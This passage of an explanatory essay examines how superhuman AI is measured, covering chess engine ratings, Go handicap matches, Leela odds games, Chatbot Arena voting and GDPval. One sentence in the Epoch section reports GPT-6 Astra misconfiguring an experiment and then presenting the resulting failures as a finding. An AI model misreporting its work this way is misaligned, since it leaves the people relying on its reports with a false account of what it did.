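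The leading engines also compete in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which ends each season with a long match between two finalists. In 2026 Stockfish beat Reckless for its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Posters in the TalkChess forum discussion *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) reported a score of 59–41, which corresponds to a 63-point rating lead. Stockfish led Reckless by only 7 points on the Chess324 list and trailed by 8 in Fischer random.

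The choice of openings probably explains much of this. Banks wrote in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that CCRL starts its games from balanced openings, and that the top engines search too deeply to outplay each other from those positions. This leads to a high draw rate and ratings that are close together. Reckless drew 90 percent of its games on the May blitz list. TCEC's organisers choose risky openings instead, which Chessdom's *Computer chess* described as necessary for getting any decisive games.

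Suppose two engines play a balanced opening twice, swapping colours in between. Both games are likely to be drawn, so the engines finish level even if one is slightly better. If the opening instead gives White a nearly winning position, the better engine may win with White and draw with Black, finishing ahead by 1½ to ½. The same small difference in skill then produces a difference in score. The TCEC finalists also played on other hardware and with other time limits, and luck can affect the score over 100 games.

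Stockfish's developers measure progress against their previous release. Stockfish 19 appeared in September 2026. According to its announcement, it gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours swapped. This comparison is a good way to check that a new version is better, but it is also open to self-play bias. CCRL's testers were only starting their Stockfish 19 matches when Banks posted the September lists.

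### Why an engine's 3,800 isn't a human 3,800

Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014, the highest rating anyone has had from FIDE, the international chess federation. In January 2026 the hundredth-ranked player was rated 2,628, according to *Abdusattorov Bounces Back In January 2026 FIDE Ratings* (2026). The 910-point difference between Carlsen's record and Stockfish's 3,792 doesn't reliably measure the engine's lead, because hardly any serious games connect CCRL's engines with FIDE's players. Lichess, a large chess server, warns its users that even ratings from two websites for human players aren't comparable.

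Rating scales may also differ in how widely they spread the same engines. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the grandmaster Kaufman compared CCRL's list with one from CEGT, another group of testers. The two lists roughly agreed around 3,500, but CCRL's ratings were 200 to 250 points higher for engines as strong as good amateurs. Kaufman attributed this to the groups' different rating software. No single correction could bring both lists into line with FIDE's ratings.

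A few old matches connect the human and program rating pools. Deep Fritz 10, which beat Kramnik in 2006, has a CCRL rating of 2,830, according to the post *CCRL scaling versus human player*. That looks about right for a program slightly better than a world champion, but the post's writer notes that Kramnik had practised against a copy for months and could see the program's stored openings during play. The writer thinks the same program on CCRL's hardware would easily beat Carlsen without those concessions. If so, CCRL's rating for Deep Fritz is too low on the human scale, but nobody has arranged a match to test this.

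In *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, one forum member offers a conversion:

$$\text{FIDE rating} = 0.70 \times \text{CCRL rating} + 840$$

The formula gives Deep Fritz a rating of 2,821 and lowers Stockfish's from 3,792 to 3,494. The same forum member dismisses extrapolation beyond the range of the data as useless, and Stockfish is far beyond the range in which engines and people still played competitive games. Its adjusted rating therefore depends largely on which line one chooses for the extrapolation.

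More games against people would do little to narrow down Stockfish's rating. If it were rated 3,494 on FIDE's scale, a human rated 2,882 who never won would draw about one game in 17. At 3,792, the human would draw about one in 95. Distinguishing between these ratings would require a champion willing to play a great many games and lose nearly all of them. According to the Stockfish project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, rating the engine on a human scale has become "virtually impossible".

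Stockfish is superhuman despite these uncertainties in the ratings. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, and CCRL rates Stockfish nearly a thousand points above Deep Fritz. Even if engine games exaggerated the gap by a factor of two, about 500 points would remain. The lists rank engines dependably but give only a rough idea of the distances between them, and the ranking is enough to show that the top engines are better than any person.

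### An average over the opponents met

Because a rating averages over opponents, it can be a poor guide to any one pairing. A possible example is the 2026 TCEC season, in which Reckless reached the final ahead of Leela, the neural-network engine that had played Stockfish in the previous six finals. One member of the TalkChess forum noted that Leela had scored 50 percent against Stockfish in the qualifying division, so Leela may have been a harder opponent for Stockfish than Reckless was.

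Uri Blass replied that the division had too few games to be meaningful and looked at earlier finals instead. Leela had lost those, scoring between 41½ and 48 points out of 100, always a little more than Reckless's 41. The comparison is suggestive but far from conclusive, because Stockfish had changed between seasons and two of Leela's scores were only half a point higher. Still, an organiser who wanted the closest final might have done better to look at results against Stockfish than at the overall standings.

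Games between programs can show that one program is far stronger than another that has beaten human champions, which is very good evidence that it is superhuman in normal play. But they can't rule out that a person has found a way to beat it, as Pelrine did with KataGo.

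## Handicap matches as a measure of the gap

Stockfish would beat a grandmaster so regularly on even terms that further games would reveal little about the size of its lead. A handicap, or odds, makes the result uncertain again by starting the stronger side at a disadvantage. The organisers increase the disadvantage until each side scores about half the points, and its size at that point measures the gap.

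Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one game gives about a rating gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 when the chances are equal and 0.0099 when one side has a 99 percent chance of winning. A balanced handicap game therefore gives about as much information as 25 of those uneven games.

One way to find the balancing handicap is to adjust it after every game. PR Newswire's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026) announced such a test in Seoul, in which a Go program would play seven professionals in turn. The handicap could change by one stone after each game, within a range from an even game to nine stones. The handicap should move towards the level at which both sides win equally often and then stay near it, although seven games leave little room to correct a bad starting guess. The organisers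 offered a bonus of 64 million won for beating the program in an even game and 300,000 won for beating it with nine stones.

In a Go handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places the handicap stones before White's first move. White normally gives up komi, except for half a point to prevent ties. Two stones are then worth about one and a half free moves, because Black gets one whole extra turn and keeps the advantage of moving first, which komi would otherwise cancel.

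### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026 and took two stones in each. He had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, a machine-written news item and therefore a weak source.

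Estimates of Shin's starting lead vary slightly. The Guangzhou newspaper put it at about 17 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on Yonhap news agency coverage, put it at 18.5. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, estimated 18 to 18.5.

| Game | Result | Points Shin lost from an 18.5-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | More than 18.5 |
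| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

Most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose the match. Morse told Lantz that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90 percent of its casual two-stone games against professionals at a minute a move.

A 2–1 score is weak statistical evidence. A player with an even chance in each game wins at least two out of three half the time. An exact 95 percent interval for Shin's chance of winning a game under these conditions runs from 9 to 99 percent. The score is still evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, because a player with a 10 percent chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3 percent of the time.

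Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* subtracts the winning margins from the starting lead to estimate how much KataGo outplayed Shin, as in the last column of the table, but warns that a Go score doesn't divide cleanly into handicap and skill. Morse gave a good reason for this caution, which is that Shin deliberately gave up points in the third game to simplify the position, something a player can safely do only when ahead. Seven points is about the size of ordinary komi, so the margin taken literally would suggest that Shin could play KataGo nearly even with no extra stones and no komi. Morse pointed this out but didn't believe it, and Shin himself said after the match that beating AI on even terms was impossible for now.

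### Headlines without the handicap

Many headlines left out the two-stone handicap. After the last game, 이데일리's *신진서, 최강 AI 카타고 꺾었다…1패 뒤 2연승 '인간의 역전승'* (2026) announced a comeback victory for humans over the strongest AI. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* followed in September. A reader who saw only these headlines would conclude that people had caught up with the programs. The phrase "first human" also needs qualifying, because Pelrine repeatedly beat KataGo in even games in 2023.

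Omitting the handicap can also make the human look better in defeat. After the first game, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) compared Shin's loss with Lee Sedol's ten years earlier. But Lee had lost an even match, while Shin lost with a head start of about 18 points, which suggests a larger gap. The headline of a report on the second game, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), did mention the two stones.

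Given the handicap, the match is consistent with KataGo being about two stones stronger than the best human when the human has far more time. It measures KataGo's lead, and Shin's victory doesn't contradict the claim that KataGo is superhuman.

### Leela's odds games

In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without one of its pieces. Volunteers have adapted the engine Leela to play such games on Lichess, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the programs on his home computers.

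Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a blitz match 14–2 to Leela, which started each game without a knight. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. Leela won seven of those games, drew five and lost two, even though Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the 14.

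These scores show that Leela is better than Nakamura at blitz, even if we don't know how much a knight is worth. A program that was only his equal after giving up a knight would still be much stronger than him in an even game. Ignoring draws, that program would score 14 or more out of 16 with the knight handicap only about once in 480 attempts.

The matches are less useful for comparing the two handicaps. Nakamura's scores correspond to a deficit of 338 rating points at knight odds and 130 at rook odds. The difference of about 200 points has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly plus or minus 300, and Kaufman had upgraded the hardware between the matches. Kaufman concluded that rook odds are larger than knight odds, but by less than many people had thought.

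A public challenge in March 2026 tested a bigger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman offered \$300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, rated above 2,700 at blitz, had a winning score overall, at 20–14. The next best was the international master Felix Xie, who lost 25–32.

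Xiong's score alone doesn't establish that he was the stronger side at these odds. If no games were drawn, an evenly matched player would score at least as well about one time in five. Xiong also had the best score of many challengers, so luck probably contributed to it. But only Xie came close, so most of Xiong's advantage over the other challengers was probably skill.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, an account from December 2025, describes a test at a slower pace. Nineteen players played Leela online from a chess club on 29 November for prize money. They had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew eight and lost five. The players' average FIDE rating was 2,166, so Leela's 71 percent score corresponds to a rating of about 2,321 at rook odds.

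Many of the players were teenagers or in their early twenties, whose ratings often lag behind their ability, so 2,321 may be too low. Leela's rating was also higher against titled players, at 2,417. Leela is set up for an opponent good enough to score half the points at the given odds, so it often accepts an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players took those draws, while stronger ones played on and gave Leela more chances to win, so a single rating doesn't fully describe its strength.

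Even with an extra rook, humans had to play very accurately to win. Lichess scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's evaluations. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds scored at least 97 percent, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 percent. According to an estimate in the tournament account, a fair match at this pace would need an opponent rated about 2,400 for rook odds and 2,600 for knight odds.

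### What else affects the result

The measured gap depends heavily on thinking time. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela had a performance rating of 2,909, almost 600 points above its result in Jerusalem, where the games were slower. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that human play usually differs by about 500 points between the two speeds and suggests that odds games widen the difference. The extra 100 points could easily be luck, because the Jerusalem rating has a 95 percent margin of about 110 points either way. Even a 500-point difference makes a result at rook odds meaningless as a measure unless the time limit is also given.

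In a second challenge, which opened on 21 March 2026, Leela started without either knight. The international master Kacper Drozdowski had just beaten this version convincingly in test games with an extra second per move, so the organisers removed that second. To win the prize, a player needed at least ten wins and more wins than losses overall. Kaufman expected this would probably take a player of about 2,700 strength.

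Time also mattered in Go. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol recalled playing AI after his retirement and losing even with two stones. He barely won a later match in which the program had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time. KataGo had the same 20-second limit against Shin, and Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says Shin's extra time was part of an attempt to give both sides roughly equal chances. The result therefore reflects both the two stones and a large time advantage, and their effects cannot be separated using three games.

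Training a program specifically for odds games can increase the measured gap without making the program better at ordinary chess. A normal engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, which works poorly when it is far behind and needs the opponent to make mistakes. Leela's odds versions keep the position complicated and avoid even exchanges because, as Kaufman explains, being behind by nine units of material to eight is better than being behind by five to four. In Kaufman's tests, these versions were far better at odds play than normal engines, at least against programs trained on human games. The queen-for-knight version used a network trained for rook odds, so a version trained for queen-for-knight odds might have beaten Xiong too.

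KataGo also has a handicap mode. According to Morse, its developers trained it by having copies that searched many continuations play copies that searched fewer, so it learned which moves trouble a weaker opponent. Morse believes the organisers turned down this feature for the match with Shin. Next year, the sponsors may turn it on and let the program think during Shin's turns, while keeping the handicap at two stones. If Shin then lost, the measured gap would grow even if KataGo were no stronger in even games.

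People also learn how to play against a particular program. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day, and said that many one-minute games at queen odds had helped him prepare. In his second game against KataGo, Shin used the "flying knife", a long, complicated opening sequence that fills much of one corner, which left KataGo less of the board on which to make up its deficit. Morse thinks KataGo's play relied on Shin making mistakes in the complications, but Shin had memorised the answers by studying with KataGo itself.

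Shin's beliefs about KataGo's settings may also have affected his play. KataGo's first move in the opening game was so unusual that he thought the program was choosing moves to exploit him. Morse said Shin then played too defensively and later overcompensated by attacking.

### Three stones between two AlphaGos

In May 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1. The figure was based on games between the programs, and neither had given a person three stones, so it did not establish that Master could beat a top professional at that handicap. Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo Zero paper, published later that year, put the two programs 1,119 rating points apart but reported no match between them, with or without a handicap.

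Stones don't convert into rating points at a fixed rate, so a gap measured in stones is hard to check against one measured in rating points. DeepMind's 2016 tests provide one rough conversion. The single-machine AlphaGo, rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, gave it four stones but kept komi, a handicap equivalent to three free moves. AlphaGo still won 77 percent of the games, the score expected from a 210-point lead, so the three moves offset about 750 points.

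The handicap in the Seoul match can also be converted to Elo points. The Yonhap-based report gave Shin a 99 percent chance of winning at the start of the third game. That figure presumably came from an engine, whose estimates are for two players as strong as the engine itself. Between equally strong players, a 99 percent chance of winning corresponds to an advantage of about 800 Elo points.

| Comparison | Free moves | Rating points | Points per move |
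|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and Crazy Stone, 2016 | 3 | 750 | 250 |
| AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Lee, 2017 | 3 | 1,119 | 373 |
| Engine estimate for two stones, 2026 | 1.5 | 800 | 530 |

The second row treats each of DeepMind's three stones as a full move. The rate rises with the strength of the players, probably because strong players waste less of a head start. DeepMind's two figures are therefore compatible. But both come from games between programs, so they could share the self-play bias that appeared in the 2016 tests. If so, a three-stone lead over an earlier AlphaGo could have been much smaller against a professional.

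Handicap stones are also a poor measure of how far a program is from perfect play. Morse thinks a perfect player could not give KataGo even one full stone, which he values at about 14 points, because the best programs can barely beat one another. But this is an expert's guess, and programs trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes and fail to exploit them in each other's play.

Results against people since 2017 give a better idea of the gap between programs and people, though they don't settle what Master could have done. FineArt's 90 percent score at two stones suggests that it could give many professionals a third stone in fast games. Shin beat KataGo with only two stones, but he had five hours a game and is probably stronger than Lee was in 2016. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match with Ke Jie, and Master never gave a professional three stones in a public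 game.

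## Language comparisons decided by people's votes

Most language work has no win condition. For example, no rule fixed beforehand determines which of two wedding speeches is better. To rank language models on such work, evaluators often ask people which of two answers they prefer and treat each choice, called a preference vote, as the result of a game. The best-known ranking of this kind is Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023 and later renamed LMArena.

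### How a vote becomes a rating

A visitor types any question or request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before choosing one of four verdicts: a win for either model, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the early system, which had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single question.

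The ratings use the same arithmetic as in chess. The operators first used Elo updates, then switched to a Bradley–Terry fit of all the votes because it gives better estimates.

The site shows some pairs more often than others because closely matched models need more votes to separate them. To stop this schedule from distorting the ratings, the operators divide each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. If one pair comes up four times as often as another, each vote on it counts a quarter as much. To account for uncertainty, they set a model's rank to one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible rating is above its highest plausible rating, so several models can share first place.

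The average model had about 8,000 votes in early 2024. For that many votes, the formula for near-equal players gives a 95 percent interval of about ±8 points, far narrower than the interval from any match against a human champion. But the points measure which answers the site's visitors prefer, and those may not be the better answers. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluators must establish construct validity before they treat a score as evidence of an ability.

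The pool also normally contains no human contestant. DeepMind could place AlphaGo on a human scale because Fan Hui had a known rating, but the Arena has no such reference point. A model could lead the list by 500 points without anyone knowing whether a good writer would beat it. The operators could add unlabeled human answers to the pool, but a person may need an hour to write what a model writes in seconds, so the site would have to delay the model's answer too.

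### What voters reward

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by giving a sample of the comparisons to experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer, looked up facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the voters 73 to 83 percent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

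| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate from voters | From expert 1 | From expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

In every case the careful graders gave the stronger model a higher win rate than the voters did. Random mistakes would have this effect. If careful graders prefer the stronger model in a share p of comparisons, and voters pick the wrong answer in a share e, the voters' win rate is

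$$p' = p\,(1 - e) + (1 - p)\,e$$

If a model gives the better answer in 89% of comparisons but voters carelessly choose the worse answer 10% of the time, the model wins about 81% of the votes, roughly the share GPT-4 Turbo received against Llama 2. Those errors would reduce a lead of about 360 rating points to about 250. Chess and Go results don't contain this error because the rules determine the winner.

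Ratings also depend on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a larger Llama 2 model on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7 percent of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3 percent of those on film recommendations, which correspond to leads of 585 and 23 rating points. Thirty prompts give only rough estimates, and the judge may have favoured GPT-4 because they belong to the same family, but the difference between topics is too large to dismiss. The Arena's overall rating averages over whatever its visitors type, and Chiang and colleagues expected those visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

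Voters also tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold text. In August 2024 the operators introduced a correction for this, which adds the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[(\xi_A - \xi_B) + \beta\,(x_A - x_B)\right]}}$$

Here ξ is a model's strength, in units of about 174 Elo points, x measures a feature of the answer, such as its length, and β is the effect of that feature, estimated from all the votes. Suppose model A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with model B, which is a lead of 70 Elo points, and A's answers are usually longer. If the extra length alone would give two equal models a 55–45 split, then length accounts for 35 of those points, and A's corrected lead is 35.

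Length mattered much more than the other features. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But the correction can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more of what the visitor needed. It also doesn't adjust for anything the operators didn't measure, such as flattery.

Voters' standards can change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people have become harder to please, based on many models on the site that stayed fixed while the public judged them for months. Unlike a checkmate, a "both are bad" vote from 2023 may not mean what it would mean today.

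### Private tests and retired models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the leaderboard and examines 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, and they acknowledge that the company has an interest in the outcome because it enters its own models on the Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes Chatbot Arena for letting some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It counts 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in 2025, plus 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none.

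Choosing the best of several scores produces a biased result even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. The 17-point gap is within the margins of error of about 20 points on each score, as expected for identical models. A developer who published only the higher score would have ranked higher by luck.

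It is less clear how much a developer gains this way. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Luck alone would produce less, since the best score among 27 equally strong versions would be about 21 points too high on average if each score had a margin of ±21 points.

The rest of the gain would come from real differences between versions. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is probably too large to be luck. A developer who picks the better version gets a model that Arena voters prefer, and new votes after release won't remove that advantage. But that version may not be better at anything else, and customers may not get it. Meta advertised Llama 4 with the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation,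 not the version it released.

Developers can also train on what Arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2 percent of the site's data and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. To test the effect of such data, they trained versions of one model with different proportions of Arena data in the training mix. Raising the proportion from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but did little to improve performance on other tasks. IBM similarly prepared its machine for Kasparov, but that machine still had to win games of ordinary chess.

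The last complaint concerns models that the operators stopped showing to visitors. The official list had 47 such models, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost disappeared. A retired model keeps a rating based on old questions and old opponents. If visitors' questions have changed since then, comparing it with a new model relies on a chain of votes collected under different conditions, which the Bradley–Terry fit cannot account for.

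The operators disputed the study, saying that they invited all developers to submit models and did not treat a developer unfairly if it chose to test fewer than a rival. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about access if every developer knew of the option, which Singh and colleagues doubt. It doesn't answer the statistical complaint, because selecting the best of many scores would bias the leaderboard even if every developer did it. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting each developer to a few versions at a time.

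By September 2026 the site also had a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. According to the software vendor Improvado, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first, but its margin of error overlapped with that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so its lead over Astra may have been luck. Other rankings had the two models level or put Astra ahead. Both companies have since released newer versions.

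### Blind comparisons with professionals

Votes can also compare models with people if both have done the same task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's test of this kind. OpenAI hired professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. The professionals also supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document.

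For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Comparisons took over an hour on average. Every model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model.

The best of the seven models in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons with the professionals. OpenAI's models improved quickly, from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o to 39 percent for GPT-5. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2.

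A win-or-tie rate counts a tie as a full success, whereas chess counts a draw as half a point. A model that wins 30 percent, ties 20 percent and loses 50 percent has a win-or-tie rate of 50 percent, but its effective win rate, which counts each tie as half a win, is 40 percent, so the professionals are ahead. GPT-5.2's win-or-tie rate of 70.9 percent could correspond to an effective win rate anywhere between 35 and 71 percent, depending on the number of ties.

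Another limitation is that each model competed against whichever professional had written the task, not against a champion. A model could beat most of these people and still lose to the best accountant or lawyer in the country. Accountancy has no equivalent of the chess tournaments that identified Kasparov, but an evaluator could create one by running blind comparisons among professionals and then matching the winners against the model.

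The conditions favoured the models in some ways. The requests spelled out the whole task, although working out what a client wants is often a large part of the job. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse. None of the tasks required talking to other people or using a company's own software.

The comparison was also not completely blind, because graders could sometimes guess the source from the many em dashes in OpenAI's models' writing, Claude's frequent use of the first person, or Grok's occasional mention of its own name. Appearance also affected the results. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Instructions that told GPT-5 to check its formatting and avoid wordiness, together with a few other improvements, raised its win rate by about five percentage points. Clients care about garbled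 slides, so rewarding good formatting is legitimate, but it makes the win rate an uncertain guide to the quality of the thinking.

Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71 percent of the time. If ties are ignored and each comparison has a right answer that each grader independently misses with probability e, the expected agreement is

$$(1 - e)^2 + e^2$$

Setting this equal to 0.71 gives e ≈ 0.18. Under these assumptions, a model whose work was always better than the professional's would still win only about 82 percent of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found direct evidence of such disagreement when they asked more experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23 percent of the new ratings, the reviewers thought GPT-5's work was better.

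Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit, because evaluators can replace the human work with output from stronger and stronger models. The testing company Artificial Analysis does something similar in its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which gives models Elo ratings based on blind comparisons of their work on the 220 public tasks. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with 1,890 points. In September, a revised version of the leaderboard placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which corresponds to an expected score of 44 percent for Astra in direct comparisons between the two.

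Without a professional's work in the pool, these ratings don't show how the models compare with people.

The Remote Labor Index compares AI systems with paid freelancers on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether the AI system's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, published in 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models complete substantially more. The 2025 figure on GDPval was 47.6 percent, which shows how much such results depend on the choice of tasks.

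### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI judged models against a standard of work instead of a rival's product. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet.

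*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, meeting an average of 65 percent of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected each of those pieces of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of its runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A grader who read only the write-up could easily have missed this.

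The newer models did not meet the employee standard either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models did, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

This is good evidence that the models were not yet superhuman at Epoch's kind of research. Passing the test would not have shown that they were, because a score of 100 percent means that the work is good enough to hand over to the model, and excellent work would get the same score as acceptable work. Epoch has already dropped one basic chart-making task because Hong and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch can now partly automate that step, but it hasn't learned whether the model makes better charts than its best designer.

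### When graders can't recognise better work

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim argues that this problem goes beyond rubrics. By "superhuman" he means far better than the top humans. He imagines evaluators in 1970 who ask grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs. The method would have worked for decades, begun to fail around the late 1990s, and produced meaningless grades ten years later. AlphaGo Zero is a real example of the same failure. It beat a human-trained network even though it agreed less often with professionals.

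Chess avoided this problem because programs could play each other. Manheim worries about work without such contests, such as medicine. Suppose an AI system detects a cancer that no radiologist can see on the scan. If the system is graded against radiologists' opinions, the detection counts as a false alarm and lowers its score. Someone could show that the system was right by checking a year later which patients developed cancer, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Treatment recommendations are even harder to evaluate, because doctors would reject one that looked wrong, so nobody would learn whether it would have worked.

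The effect on a head-to-head test depends on how often graders choose the wrong answer. The table shows the results a model would get if its work were always better than the best human's.

| Share of comparisons graded wrongly | Model's score | Apparent lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | no finite value |
| 10% | 90% | 382 |
| 18% | 82% | 263 |
| 30% | 70% | 147 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | −70 |

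The model appears exactly level with the best human when graders can't tell the difference and guess, and worse when its better answers look like mistakes to them.

The table also suggests that Manheim's argument is more limited than it might seem. Graders who are wrong 18 percent of the time can't measure the size of a large lead, but they can still detect that a lead exists. A model that scored 82 percent over 100 fair comparisons with the best practitioners would clearly be ahead. Graders would miss such a lead only if their error rate were close to 50 percent or there were too few comparisons. In the middle of the table, the greater danger is that graders systematically prefer something other than quality. Graders who like long answers, for example, could give an 82 percent score to a model that is no better than the practitioners.

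### How far graders can see

Judging work is often easier than doing it. Few people could have found AlphaGo's best moves, but grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess solutions learned to find similar ones. A mathematician can check a proof that nobody had managed to find, and Manheim accepts that people will probably know when AI is superhuman at mathematics. In GDPval, reviewing a piece of work took 109 minutes on average, while the professionals reported needing 404 minutes to do the task.

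That saving in time doesn't show the reviews were accurate, and the 71 percent agreement between graders suggests many weren't. Some work is also hard to judge without redoing it. For example, a person can read and like a market analysis in ten minutes without knowing whether its figures are right.

Graders judge better with more time and better tools. The Berkeley students who checked facts saw a larger gap between strong and weak models than ordinary voters did. Using several graders also helps. If each is wrong 18 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 9 percent of the time. But extra graders don't correct a mistake they all share, and experts trained in the same tradition may well all believe that a superior treatment is wrong.

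AI systems can assist the graders, but so far they are imperfect substitutes. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, close to the 71 percent agreement between experts. This level of agreement makes the grader useful for cheap comparisons, but it is much weaker evidence that the grader could recognise work that is better than any expert's, because its developers trained it to imitate the experts' choices.

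Consistency checks can reveal errors without anyone judging the quality of an answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr look for answers that contradict one another, since at least one of them must be wrong even if nobody knows which. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of practically identical positions. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get better and then worse again, although a record can only improve. In a legal test, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

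Such checks are especially useful for finding hidden weaknesses like the one Pelrine exploited in KataGo. Burden asks whether a program that beat a world champion but lost to an amateur would count as good at chess. An evaluator would want to find such failures before anyone relied on the program.

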